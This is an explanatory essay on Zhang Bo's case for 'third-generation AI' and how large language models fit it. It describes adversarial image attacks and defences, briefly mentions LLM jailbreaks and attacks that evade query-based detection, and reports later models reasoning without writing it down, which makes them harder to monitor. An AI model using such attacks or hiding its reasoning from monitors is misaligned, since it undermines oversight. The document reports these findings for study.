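# Zhang Bo's case for "third-generation AI" and his response to large language models

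## Who Zhang Bo is and what he means by three generations of AI

Zhang Bo (张钹, born 1935) is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He divides the history of artificial intelligence into generations. First-generation AI worked from knowledge people wrote down, while second-generation AI learns from data. Zhang thinks each approach has faults that it cannot fix alone, and he calls for a third generation that uses both knowledge and data. He wants it to be robust, meaning it keeps giving correct answers when its input is disturbed or unfamiliar, and interpretable, meaning people can understand why it gave a particular output.

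Zhang set out the case at length in 2020 with two Tsinghua colleagues, Zhu Jun and Su Hang, about two years before ChatGPT was released. Large language models are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. They grew out of second-generation methods and went much further than most people expected, so Zhang has had to explain where they fit among his three generations.

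### Career

Zhang comes from Fuqing in Fujian province. He graduated from Tsinghua's department of automatic control in 1958 and has taught at the university ever since, according to his official Tsinghua biography, *张钹院士简介*. He turned to AI in 1978, when he moved to the computer science department. TMTPost's *中国AI，一条没断过的清华血脉*, a column on the history of AI at Tsinghua, credits him with starting an introductory AI course there and compiling its textbook from foreign material.

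Zhang Bo was drawn to AI partly because few people in China thought much of it. He told pupils at his old secondary school in September 2026 that control engineering had seemed too mature and that he wanted to work where nobody had been, according to the reporter Zhang Liqing's account of the talk (2026, *院士学长张钹返校，以AI哲思赋能附中育人新程*). He chose the field together with his younger brother Zhang Ling, a mathematician at Anhui University. Zhang Bo was a visiting scholar at the University of Illinois from 1980 to 1982. International calls were too expensive, so the brothers did their research by airmail, in small handwriting on thin paper, and one exchange of letters took 20 days.

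Their main joint work is a theory of problem solving based on quotient spaces. Mathematicians form a quotient by declaring some elements of a set equivalent and treating each class of equivalent elements as a single element. For example, suppose a driver has to cross a city with 10,000 junctions. Grouping the junctions into 100 districts lets the driver first look for a chain of connected districts from start to destination, then search for streets only inside those districts. If no chain exists, there is no route, and the driver can skip the detailed search. If a chain exists but the streets inside it don't connect, the driver tries another chain.

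The brothers' theory covers the general case: how to describe a problem at different levels of detail, how to move between those descriptions, and how much computation this saves. They applied it to search, to reasoning with vague concepts and to planning robots' tasks and movements, according to *Bo ZHANG*, Zhang's faculty page at Tsinghua University. The work on hierarchical problem solving won a third-class National Natural Science Award in 1995, the year Zhang joined the academy.

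This work involves reasoning over explicit structures, so it is closer to the first generation than to the second. But Zhang also published in the 1990s on how certain neural networks learn, and from 2007 he co-wrote papers on machine learning with Zhu Jun. His later criticism of deep learning should therefore not be attributed simply to loyalty to symbolic AI. He became dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and later its honorary dean, the title Tsinghua University gives him in *Tsinghua Launches Foundation Model Research Center*.

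### First-generation AI: Deep Blue

Symbolic AI rests on the assumption that thinking consists of operating on symbols by rules. A symbol stands for something, such as a fever or a bacterium, and a rule states what to conclude from a set of symbols. For example, if an organism has a certain appearance and the patient has a certain history, the conclusion might be to suspect a particular infection. The program combines symbols only by their form, and people supply the meaning. In *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence"), Zhang, Zhu and Su (2020) give several examples of this approach, including MYCIN, a 1970s program that diagnosed blood infections and prescribed antibiotics.

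Symbolic AI is interpretable because anyone who can read the rules can follow how such a system reached its answer. But people have to enter its knowledge, mostly by hand. Zhang and his co-authors compare building a usable store of common sense to the Manhattan Project.

Their main illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997. They trace its success to three "elements":

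- **Knowledge.** Deep Blue's rules of play came from 700,000 games by chess masters and a large number of endgames with five or six pieces left. Masters also played against the program, and its developers used those games to tune 6,000 parameters in its evaluation function, the formula that scores how good a position is.
- **Algorithms.** Deep Blue looked ahead through possible moves and replies, and used a method called alpha-beta pruning to skip most of them. Suppose the program has already found a move that guarantees it an even game. It turns to a second move and sees a reply that costs it the queen. It has no need to look at the opponent's other replies, because the second move is already worse than the first, and it drops that whole branch.
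- **Computing power.** The machine could examine 200 million steps a second. The paper gives 50 million positions in three minutes as an equivalent, which must be a slip, since three minutes at that speed comes to 36 billion.

Zhang and colleagues do not consider the achievement a very good model of intelligence. They call chess the simplest kind of game because both players see the whole board and the rules never change. People make most of their decisions with incomplete information and in uncontrolled surroundings.

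### Second-generation AI: AlphaGo

A neural network contains no written rules. The simplest one is the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt proposed in 1958. It takes several numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight w₁, w₂ and so on, and adds up the results. If the sum exceeds a threshold b, the output is 1, and otherwise it is 0:

y = 1 if Σ wⱼxⱼ > b, and y = 0 if Σ wⱼxⱼ ≤ b.

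A modern network stacks many layers of similar units, hence the name "deep learning." To train it, researchers show it an example with a known answer and measure how far off its output is. Backpropagation then works back through the layers to calculate each weight's share of the error, and gradient descent shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many examples, the weights hold what the network has learned, but in a form that nobody can simply read.

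This worked very well. Zhang and colleagues cite image recognition on ImageNet, a standard test collection, where the error rate fell from 50% in 2011 to 3.57% in 2015, below the human rate of 5.1%. They describe AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, as the peak of the second generation. Before 2015, the best Go programs played only at the level of a strong amateur.

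AlphaGo also has three elements, but data replaces knowledge. According to the paper, a later version called AlphaGo Zero learned from on the order of a hundred million games against itself, while people have played about 30 million valid games in the history of Go. The algorithms were deep learning, reinforcement learning (which strengthens the choices that lead to a win) and Monte Carlo tree search (which samples promising lines of play instead of working through all of them). The computing power came from 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. Zhang and his co-authors were most struck that programs of this kind needed no help from experts and worked directly from raw pixels, raw sound waves or the layout of the board.

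The two examples do not fit the scheme neatly. Deep Blue's 700,000 master games count as knowledge, while AlphaGo Zero's games count as data. The difference must be that Deep Blue's games end up as rules and scores that a person can state, while AlphaGo Zero's end up as weights in a network. That distinction is workable, but it depends on how the material is used rather than what kind of material it is, and it leaves room for argument about where a given system belongs. AlphaGo's tree search also steps through explicit moves, much as Deep Blue's did, so even the second generation's best-known system was not purely a neural network.

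The first two generations are numbered in the order in which they dominated the field. Zhang and colleagues say that both approaches started in the 1950s, and the perceptron is more than a decade older than MYCIN.

### Third-generation AI and the fourth element

Third-generation AI combines the two lists, giving it four elements: knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power. Zhang uses "knowledge" to mean explicit knowledge, which is facts, rules and concepts in a form people can read. He wants it back because deep learning without it has proved fragile and opaque. The triple-space model, the 2020 design for bringing it back, links a space of raw features, a space of word-like vectors and a space of symbols.

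The first two generations describe AI that already existed, but the third is a research programme, and the paper gives no example of it comparable to Deep Blue or AlphaGo. This makes the claim harder to test than it looks, because one can always say that a disappointing system was not yet third-generation and that a successful one must have had knowledge in it somewhere. Zhang still presented the same four elements and three generations to the pupils in 2026.

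### How the idea took shape before 2020

Zhang traces the idea of third-generation AI to 2014. Tsinghua's AI institute opened its Center for Fundamental Theories, directed by Zhu Jun, on 13 May 2019. At the opening, Zhang said that researchers at the university had been discussing the future of AI since 2014. Xinhua reported his remarks the next day in *Chinese university aims to bring trust, resilience to next-generation AI* (2019). The 2020 paper also describes 2014 as a time when researchers were finding one defect of deep learning after another. Both accounts are recollections from five or six years later. TMTPost dates the "third-generation" framework to 2015 but cites no document.

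In 2017 Zhang published a three-page article, "Artificial intelligence in the post-deep learning era", in a journal of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. He and his co-authors cited it in 2020 for what they regard as the core difficulty in understanding a machine's decisions. The machine works with features it has extracted from data, people reason with meanings and background knowledge, and the two do not have the same structure. Much of the 2020 design is meant to bridge that gap.

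Zhang had already described the three generations in his 2019 speech. According to Xinhua's account, the first generation follows clear logical rules and can solve well-defined problems but cannot learn. The second can learn but is weak in explainability and robustness. The third has to be comprehensible and more robust if people are to use it where security or safety is at stake. The Xinhua report does not explain how to build third-generation AI. The four elements and the plan for combining them appeared in the paper sixteen months later.

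### Similar schemes

Zhang was not alone in this, in China or elsewhere. Zhuang, Wu and Chen (2017), with a colleague at Zhejiang University, proposed in *Challenges and opportunities* to combine data-driven learning with human common sense and intuition. They expected the result to be explainable, more robust and more general. They called it "AI 2.0", but the remedy is close to what Zhang calls third-generation AI.

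The best-known three-stage scheme comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which divides AI into three "waves": handcrafted knowledge, statistical learning and contextual adaptation. In 2018 DARPA launched "AI Next", a funding campaign to bring about the third. People at Tsinghua knew of the campaign. *大模型时代的认知智能*, a lecture by the Tsinghua professor Tang Jie, includes a slide from 2019 that sets three generations of AI beside it.

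The first two stages are practically the same in both schemes, but the third differs. DARPA defines its third wave by an ability, building models of a situation and adapting to it, and leaves open what such systems should consist of. Zhang defines his third generation by its ingredients and predicts that they will make AI robust and interpretable. His claim is more specific and could more easily turn out to be wrong, because somebody might build a robust system with no explicit knowledge in it, or add the knowledge and find the system as fragile as before. Zhang's date of 2014 would put the Tsinghua discussions before the 2018 campaign, but the evidence for that date is his own account, and a three-part history of AI is obvious enough that several people could have thought of it independently.

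### What "safe" means, and who sells it

Zhang and colleagues want third-generation technology to be "safe, trustworthy, reliable and extensible". By "safe" they mainly mean reliable and hard to fool, though readers who know AI safety from debates about machines escaping human control are likely to misread the word. The Chinese term, 安全, covers both safety and security. When Zhang and colleagues ask why deep learning is so fragile, they list "easily attacked", "deceived" and "unsafe" together, as if these were much the same complaint. Xinhua's example from 2019 is a photograph of a sloth that an AI system mistakes for a racing car after someone alters the image too slightly to notice. Zhang has also spoken about AI governance, which is a separate subject.

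The company RealAI sells safety in this sense under Zhang's label. In a recruitment notice, RealAI (2025) says it was founded in July 2018 and launched from Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It describes its business as safe, trustworthy, reliable and extensible third-generation AI, which is almost word for word the phrase in the 2020 paper. It also says its several hundred customers include ministries and state-owned enterprises. The Chinese technology site Leiphone lists a story about RealAI on its topic page for Zhang, *张钹*.

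The institute Zhang led therefore had a commercial offshoot that stood to gain from the idea's success, two years before he and his co-authors argued for it in a scientific journal. The paper lists a grant from the National Natural Science Foundation of China as its funding and does not mention the company. RealAI's notice names the institute but not Zhang, so a personal financial stake remains unproven. His only documented tie to a company is with Microsoft. He joined the technical advisory board of Microsoft Research Asia in 1997, and *Zhang, Bo* (IDG/McGovern Institute, Tsinghua University, 2019) still listed him as a technical consultant there.

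## The 2020 argument against learning from data alone

The case for third-generation AI depends on the second generation having faults that more data will not fix. Zhang and colleagues look for those faults in the theory of machine learning and illustrate them with two image-recognition experiments from their own group.

### What the theory promises

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples with known answers. Suppose x is a photograph and y is its correct label. Some true function f takes every photograph to its label, and the program has to get close to f using only a sample of photographs. It chooses from a family F of candidate functions fθ, one for each setting θ of the network's weights, and picks

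f* = arg min E[l(fθ(x), y)], with fθ in F.

Here l is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer fθ(x) gets further from the right answer y. E stands for the average over the data, and "arg min" means the candidate for which that average is smallest. According to Zhang and colleagues, f* approaches the true function as the data accumulate, provided that three assumptions hold:

- Independence: the researchers choose the loss and the family of functions without regard to the data.
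- Large capacity: the number of examples grows without limit.
- Completeness: the examples leave nothing out and contain no noise.

A deep network can approximate practically any function, so it should be able to find the true one. The authors think practice has confirmed this. For example, the accuracy of speech recognition with little background noise was stuck at about 80% until 2001 but had passed 95% by 2017.

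But real observations are always incomplete and noisy, so the choice of network matters a great deal. A network that is too simple misses the pattern, while one that is too complex also learns chance features of the sample. For example, a wiggly curve can pass through ten imprecise measurements of points on a straight line but predict the eleventh badly. Researchers can discourage this, but the authors say a network trained on poor data will still generalise badly.

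The completeness assumption is stricter than it needs to be, because random noise mostly averages out. If one cat photograph in twenty has a wrong label, "cat" is still the most common label for such pictures, and this will be clear in a large sample. Gaps in the data are a bigger problem. The formula measures a candidate's average loss over the inputs that come up, so a candidate can score almost perfectly and still be wrong about inputs that almost never come up. No collection of photographs covers every possible arrangement of pixels, and an attacker can look for inputs the collection misses.

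### The mountain and the bird

The group did that with a photograph of the Alps. Inception v3, an image-recognition network from Google, classified the original correctly with 94.39% confidence. The researchers then computed a faint pattern of noise and added it to the photograph. After ten rounds of adjustment, the picture looked the same to a person, but the network classified it as a dog with 99.99% confidence.

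The method is a kind of training in reverse. Training holds the picture fixed and shifts the weights to reduce the error, while the attack holds the weights fixed and shifts the pixels to increase it. In each round t it updates a direction g and then the picture x:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇J/‖∇J‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α·sign(gₜ₊₁)

The gradient ∇J shows how to change each pixel to increase the error fastest. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, up or down, so each pixel moves by the same small amount α. The term μgₜ carries over part of the previous round's direction, which helps the search get past small local peaks in the error.

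Zhang and colleagues present one photograph and give no success rate, so the example shows that such failures exist but not how common they are. They say that such attacks transfer well between networks. This makes the attacks more worrying, because an attacker may not need access to the target system's weights.

The bird experiment examined units inside VGG-16, an older network. Unit 147, in a late layer, responded most strongly to a small feature of a bird's head, and the network relied mainly on that feature to recognise birds. The unit also responded strongly to adversarial examples showing a person, a beer bottle and a horse, which the network classified as birds.

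Zhang and his coauthors conclude that deep networks pick up fragments that recur in the training pictures but miss the parts that carry meaning. In their terms, deep learning achieves sensation but not perception. They want a machine to recognize a dog by its legs, head and tail, and to combine these parts into a stable concept of a dog. Fragments like the one that activates unit 147 do not correspond to such parts, so they cannot be combined in this way.

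One unit is weak evidence for such a general claim. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered until the network gives the wrong answer, here "bird". A unit that contributes to that answer would be expected to respond, and it might have done so even if it normally stood for a complete bird's head. Another result in the 2020 paper points the other way. The group had trained a six-layer network on pictures of people, cars, elephants and birds against plain backgrounds, with a penalty that kept most units inactive. Some output units came to respond to the outline of a face or a whole object. The group stresses that this captured only part of the meaning, but the network learned this much from pictures alone.

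### Defences, and how long they last

The same group has built defences against adversarial examples. An ordinary noise filter does little, because any noise it leaves can grow from layer to layer of the network. The group therefore trained a filter to make the cleaned picture produce nearly the same activity in the network's upper layers as the undisturbed original. The filter removed only part of the attack, but it also added a pattern that worked against the attack. It won the defence task in a contest at the NIPS machine learning conference in 2017 and an invitational contest in Las Vegas in 2018.

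Another defence combines the predictions of several networks. Similar networks tend to fail together, so the group rewarded them for differing. All of them should agree on the right answer, but they should disagree about the wrong ones. If one network's second choice for the Alps is "dog", another's should be something else, and an attacker who pushes the picture towards "dog" will then have trouble deceiving them all at once. In training, the group subtracts a diversity score from the networks' ordinary loss:

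diversity = α·H + β·log(ED)

H measures how widely the combined prediction spreads over the possible labels. ED grows as the networks' predictions about wrong labels diverge, and is largest when those predictions, written as vectors, are at right angles to one another.

Zhang and colleagues write that most defences rest on experience rather than proof, and that later attacks break many of them within a very short time. They say an important reason is that deep learning only fits functions and lacks a person's understanding of the problem. Their source is a 2016 news feature in *Nature*, which is weak support for a claim that most of their argument depends on.

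### Would explicit knowledge help?

Suppose that networks are as fragile as the paper claims. It does not yet follow that explicit knowledge is the cure.

The best reason to think that data alone are not enough is theoretical. When data are incomplete, many functions fit them equally well, so something other than the data is needed to choose between them. The 2020 paper illustrates this with inductive logic programming, a first-generation method in which the examples, the background knowledge and the learned rule are all statements in logic. The program looks for a rule that is consistent with the background knowledge and covers as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible. More background knowledge leaves fewer rules to consider, so the program can learn from a small sample.

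This is a good argument that a learner needs some constraint beyond its data, but the constraint doesn't have to be explicit. Researchers also constrain a network through its architecture, penalties in its loss, or training on altered copies of the same pictures. Both of the group's defences work in roughly this way. Neither contains a fact or rule about dogs or mountains, so the most concrete robustness gains in the paper came from second-generation methods.

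Explicit knowledge, such as the rule that birds have beaks, also helps only if the system can detect a beak in the picture. If the detector is a neural network, an attacker can target it. Rules might still make the attack harder. A system that labels a picture "dog" but finds no legs, head or tail in it could flag the contradiction, so the attacker would have to deceive several detectors consistently. To measure how much this helps, researchers would train the same network with and without the knowledge, let attackers adapt to each version, and compare the results. Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison.

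### The bottleneck that wasn't

In the 2020 paper, Zhang took the defects that researchers had been finding in deep learning since 2014 as a sign that it had reached a bottleneck. This was a common view in Chinese AI at the time. *Chinese AI companies brace for winter as technology and market face bottleneck* (Xiang, 2019) described "bottleneck" as the industry's buzzword at the start of that year. Yuan Peijiang, founder of the start-up SensingTech, was among those who said the current technology had reached one.

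If the claim was about what deep learning would be able to do, it was wrong. It already fitted badly with the paper's own milestones, since the ImageNet error rate of 3.57%, AlphaGo's victory and 95% accuracy in speech recognition all came after 2014. A much harder test came in November 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196*. The proof could not have been in Claude's training data, because it did not exist yet. It is hard to see how a system that only recognised familiar fragments could have contributed to it.

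Mathematics does suit such systems, though. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that reinforcement learning had succeeded where the rules are clear, the feedback is certain and data are easy to get, and that its performance often dropped sharply where information was missing. The proof checker Lean supplies clear rules and certain feedback. It is also explicit knowledge in Zhang's sense, since people wrote down its logical rules and anyone can read them. Lean checks the steps of a proof, but Claude and Alpoge had to find them. The result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that learning from data had reached its limit, but it also gives some support to combining networks with explicit rules where the answer has to be right.

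### Robustness since 2020

The complaint about robustness has held up much better. In *Artificial Intelligence Resilience*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on how well AI systems withstand disturbance and attack, and concluded that large models are still not robust enough. Slightly rewording a prompt can change a language model's performance considerably. Attackers can also "jailbreak" a model, getting it to produce harmful output despite its safety training. One such attack uses a small model to alter the probabilities with which a large one chooses its next words. Models that handle both pictures and text are vulnerable too.

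The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers add correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. Li and colleagues estimate that it adds between 50% and 2,000% to the cost of training and lowers accuracy by 5% to 20%. Attackers also adapt. Some now vary the size of their steps to evade defences that detect suspicious series of queries, which brings their success rate back up. Zhang and his co-authors described much the same pattern in 2020.

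The review summarises existing studies and was last revised in November 2025, so it offers little evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Still, most of the defences it lists against deliberate attacks contain no explicit knowledge. One makes random changes to several copies of a prompt and combines the model's answers, which resembles the group's use of diverse networks. Explicit knowledge is used mainly for other purposes, such as reducing factual errors and keeping a model's reasoning logically consistent.

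### Interpretability since 2020

Zhang still called second-generation AI "black-box learning" in September 2026, according to Zhang Liqing's report of his school talk. His own group had tried to explain how neural networks reach their answers. One of its methods attaches an adjustable gate to each output channel of a network, then searches for the smallest set of open gates that leaves the answer almost unchanged. In the higher layers, the pattern of open gates differed between categories of image. But Zhang and colleagues conceded that explanations applied to a network after training may not match how it works.

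Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) have since gone much further in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study of the individual units of the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of unit activations in each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most units had a single role or one that far outweighed the rest. AI agents wrote a short description of each unit, and a second model used the descriptions to predict whether a unit would respond to a passage. Its predictions were 95% accurate when the alternative was random text.

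This weakens the inference from the bird's head, because it suggests that learned units often have a meaning people can state. But the problem remains, because some units do respond to unrelated things, and the study covers one language model, while VGG-16 processes images. Knowing what a unit responds to is also far from enough to explain why a model gave a particular answer.

Other tools aim closer to that. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a method for reading the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. They found that the improved version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning, but they describe the work as preliminary.

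Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith and seven co-authors at Google DeepMind announced a turn from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. The difficulty of the original goal is only part of the reason, since Lindsey also cites an urgent need to investigate misbehaviour in current models.

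Part of that urgency comes from how much harder it has become to follow the reasoning of some of the most capable models. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can read it. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

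## How the 2020 paper proposed to combine knowledge and data

A neural network turns a photograph into a long list of numbers, while a rule such as "birds have beaks" consists of symbols. Combining data with explicit knowledge requires making the two work together. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The dual-space model keeps numbers and symbols separate but connects them, while the single-space model turns the symbols into numbers as well. They propose a triple-space model that uses both methods together.

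### The dual-space model

The dual-space model is meant to work like a brain. One part handles perception using vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, and the other reasons with symbols. Zhang and colleagues believe that the brain joins the two seamlessly, and that a computer able to do the same could overcome deep learning's opacity and fragility.

The paper's example of reasoning is Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. Watson drew on about 200 million printed pages' worth of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news reports and literature, far too much for people to enter by hand. Starting from a set of seed documents, it collected related pages from the web, extracted short passages, scored them and merged them according to their scores. To answer a question, Watson broke it into parts, searched for possible answers and narrowed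 them down to about 100. It then looked for evidence for each answer, scored that evidence partly by the reliability of its source, and ranked the answers by confidence. This was progress on two weaknesses of earlier symbolic systems, which had mostly relied on hand-entered facts and strict logic.

But Watson's symbols had no link to anything it could see or hear, a gap known as the symbol grounding problem. A program can store the sentence "dogs have tails" without being able to recognise a tail. Zhang and colleagues call the meaning that people supply "parasitic", and they want machines to acquire "intrinsic" meaning through their own senses. This requires a step they call "raising", in which the system uses knowledge as a guide to lift features from the vector space into the space of symbols.

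The group's main example of raising is Triple-GAN, which consists of three neural networks trained against one another. The generator receives a label, such as "dog", and produces a matching picture. The classifier receives a real picture and labels it. The discriminator receives pairs of pictures and labels and tries to identify those from the real labelled data. To fool the discriminator, the generator has to learn what dogs look like and the classifier has to label pictures correctly. This lets the group train on many unlabelled pictures. Classification improved, and the group concluded that the networks had learned prior knowledge of objects, which it equates with the intrinsic meaning of a symbol.

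That conclusion goes too far. People chose the labels, and whatever the generator learned about dogs is stored in its weights rather than as explicit knowledge, so it does not lead to symbolic reasoning. Triple-GAN shows that a network can learn more from a few labels, but this ability would be just as useful in a single-space model.

Some concepts cannot come from looking at pictures at all. Zhang and colleagues give eating and sleeping as examples, and suggest that a machine would have to learn them by acting and seeing what happens. Reinforcement learning does this by estimating how much future reward each situation s promises:

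V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)].

Here r is the next reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If a robot's next move earns nothing but leads to a situation worth 10, then with γ = 0.9 its present situation is worth 9. A robot could learn this way to recharge before its battery runs out, but V(s) is only a number, and the paper gives no method for turning such numbers into a concept like "tired". It also lists using expert knowledge efficiently in reinforcement learning as an unsolved problem.

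### The single-space model

The single-space model keeps all processing in vectors, because computers handle them quickly and deep learning already works with them. Text therefore has to become vectors too. The paper explains word embedding through a method called skip-gram, in which a program learns to predict which words appear near a given word. For a word w and a possible neighbour c, the probability is

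p(c|w) = exp(v_c·v_w) / Σ exp(v_c′·v_w).

Each word has a vector v. The dot product v_c·v_w multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results, and the sum Σ runs over every possible neighbour c′. Suppose the vector for "bird" is (1, 2) and there are only three possible neighbours:

| Neighbour | Vector | Dot product with (1, 2) | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
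| nest | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.72 |
| sky | (0, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.27 |
| invoice | (1, −1) | −1 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

The exponentials add up to about 27.84, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities. If "sky" appears near "bird" in real text more often than its calculated probability, training adjusts the vectors to raise that probability. "Bird" and "owl" appear near many of the same words, so their vectors end up close together. Zhang and colleagues call the result a "quasi-semantic" space because it captures some of what words mean. Similar methods can embed sentences or whole knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts about how things are related.

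A network can then translate by choosing one word at a time. If x is the source sentence and y₁, y₂ and so on are the words of the translation, the probability of the whole translation is

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|x, y₁) · p(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

Zhang and his co-authors acknowledged that this method made fewer errors than older ones. But it could still make serious errors that nobody could explain, so they wanted to add linguistic knowledge.

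### Repairing deep learning from inside

In a single space, knowledge has to act through the training. One of the group's methods took readable topics from texts that accompanied pictures or videos. It then penalised the network when its features did not match those topics:

total loss = loss on the task + λ × mismatch with the topics.

The number λ sets how much the topics matter. If the method works, people can trace a decision back to features with names.

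Zhang and colleagues put more weight on Bayesian learning, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates it as data d arrive:

p(hᵢ|d) = α · p(d|hᵢ) · p(hᵢ).

The last term is the prior, which is how likely hypothesis hᵢ seemed before seeing the data. The middle term measures how well the hypothesis predicts the data, and α makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose every bird in a collection of photographs has both a beak and sky behind it. "Birds have beaks" and "birds have sky behind them" then fit the photographs equally well. If a researcher gave them priors of 0.9 and 0.1, the photographs don't change those probabilities. A program that averages over both hypotheses is therefore 90% confident that a beaked animal indoors is a bird. An ordinary network might have learned to rely on the sky and confidently concluded that the animal was not a bird.

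A large network has too many possible settings to average over them all, so researchers approximate the average. The group also developed a version that accepts logical statements as constraints. This is the most explicit use of knowledge on the single-space route, though someone still has to supply the prior or the logical statements.

The authors thought larger models made this kind of help more necessary. When data are limited and a model has billions or hundreds of billions of parameters, many settings of its weights fit the training data equally well but perform very differently on new data. They submitted the paper in July 2020, a month after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, but did not mention the model.

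Zhang and colleagues report that in their own test of the single-space route, question answering from text and pictures was far below human level, and only slightly better than random guessing on multiple-choice questions. In one example, the system had to work out how many types of layer lie below the continental crust, using a picture and a passage about plate tectonics. It embedded the words, used keywords to find the relevant parts of the picture, merged the two sets of vectors and picked the closest of three answers, "2". Zhang and colleagues explain that the results were poor because words lose much of their meaning when embedded, and the features taken from pictures have little meaning to begin with.

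### The triple-space model and the missing step

The triple-space model puts the quasi-semantic space between raw features and symbols. Information can travel up from features to symbols or down from symbols to vectors. Zhang and his co-authors combined the dual-space model with deep learning because they trusted neither on its own. They knew too little about the brain to be sure of the dual-space model, and could not say whether meanings that a machine learned by interacting with its surroundings would match human ones. They were also unsure how far better algorithms could repair deep learning. Working on both approaches was sensible, but it did not yet amount to a design.

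The paper specifies the downward direction well, since skip-gram has a formula and working software, but does little more than name the upward direction. Suppose a camera picks up an animal in fog, and its features fit "dog" with 60% probability and "fox" with 40%. If the system settles on "dog", it may reason correctly from a false premise. If it keeps both, it needs rules for reasoning with uncertain perceptions, and someone has to decide when new evidence should overturn them. The paper describes no procedure for handling such cases, no training objective for the three spaces together, and no experiment that uses all three.

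The proposal is also circular, because knowledge is supposed to guide how features are raised into symbols, while the symbols in that knowledge get their meaning from the raised features. Perhaps the knowledge and the features could develop together, as they seem to in children, but the paper does not explain how a machine would begin.

### Marcus and Sutton

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2020) had called for hybrid systems in *The Next Decade in AI*, seven months before the Tsinghua paper appeared. He focused on what symbols make possible, whereas Zhang was mainly concerned with where they get their meaning. In one example, a simple neural network is trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which end in 0. Given 1111, it returns 1110, because the last digit was 0 in every training example. A programmer would write f(x) = x, which works for any number because x is a variable.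 But variables do not explain how a system learns, so Marcus wanted to combine symbols with something like deep learning. GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, had answered seventeen instead of seven when asked how many frogs were on a log after two of six left and three joined. Marcus predicted that systems without detailed, structured models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2".

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, had drawn the opposite conclusion from the history of AI. He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into systems, which helps at first, but progress then stalls and the breakthrough comes from general methods that use much more computing power. Since computing keeps getting cheaper, methods that can use more of it eventually perform better. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer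 vision.

The two sides can interpret the same machines in opposite ways. Zhang and colleagues present Deep Blue as a success for knowledge, but Sutton says it won through massive search, beating the approach of building programs on an understanding of chess. Zhang considers AlphaGo the peak of the second generation, Marcus calls it a hybrid because it uses a search tree, and Sutton credits its search and learning. These descriptions are all partly right, so the history of games cannot settle the argument.

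Marcus replied that Sutton's successes came from closed domains, and that common sense is open-ended. That was a reasonable objection in 2020, when GPT-2 could not keep track of frogs or of clothes left at the dry cleaner's. Sutton has not changed his mind. He told *Nature* in 2025 that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", in a feature that Scientific American reprinted as *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*. The feature also describes a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which most members doubted that neural networks alone would reach human-level intelligence. What researchers have built since is better evidence than a survey of opinion.

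### Which route worked

Language models grew out of the single-space route. Leaving the source sentence x out of the translation formula gives the probability of each word given the words before it, which is what a language model learns to predict. These models recover much of the meaning that simple embeddings lose. Skip-gram gives "bank" the same vector whether the text is about money or a river, while a language model adjusts the vector to the surrounding words.

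The warning about size concerned large models trained on limited data, and it did not anticipate that developers would increase the data as well. *智能计算技术的历史性突破与巨大挑战*, by the computer scientist Li Guojie (2025), says that the striking results appeared only once models reached hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Li quoted Sutton's essay to explain this success, but still described large models as black boxes that nobody can properly explain. Sutton's general methods thus produced the abilities, but at least one of Zhang's two complaints, the lack of explainability, still applied.

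Explicit knowledge came back as an addition to these models. Retrieval systems find relevant passages in documents and give them to the model before it answers, much as Watson gathered evidence. Other systems have the model write a short program, run it and put the result back into words, so that ordinary code does the calculation. Scientific American reported that in 2025 the model Grok 4 scored 25.4% on a very hard academic test on its own, and 38.6% with tools such as web search and code execution. Those figures do not show how much of the gain came from symbolic calculation and how much from looking things up.

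The closest thing to a fair test of the dual-space idea comes from the AI researcher Jiayuan Mao. Her system uses a neural network to recognise objects, such as a red rubber ball, and a symbolic program to answer questions about how they are arranged. Mao told the journalist who wrote the Scientific American article that a pure neural network needed 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task. The hybrid reached the same accuracy with a tenth as many examples, and 92% with 1% as many. This supports Zhang's claim that knowledge lets machines learn from less data. But the task used simple objects and categories chosen in advance, which avoids most of the difficulty of turning features into symbols.

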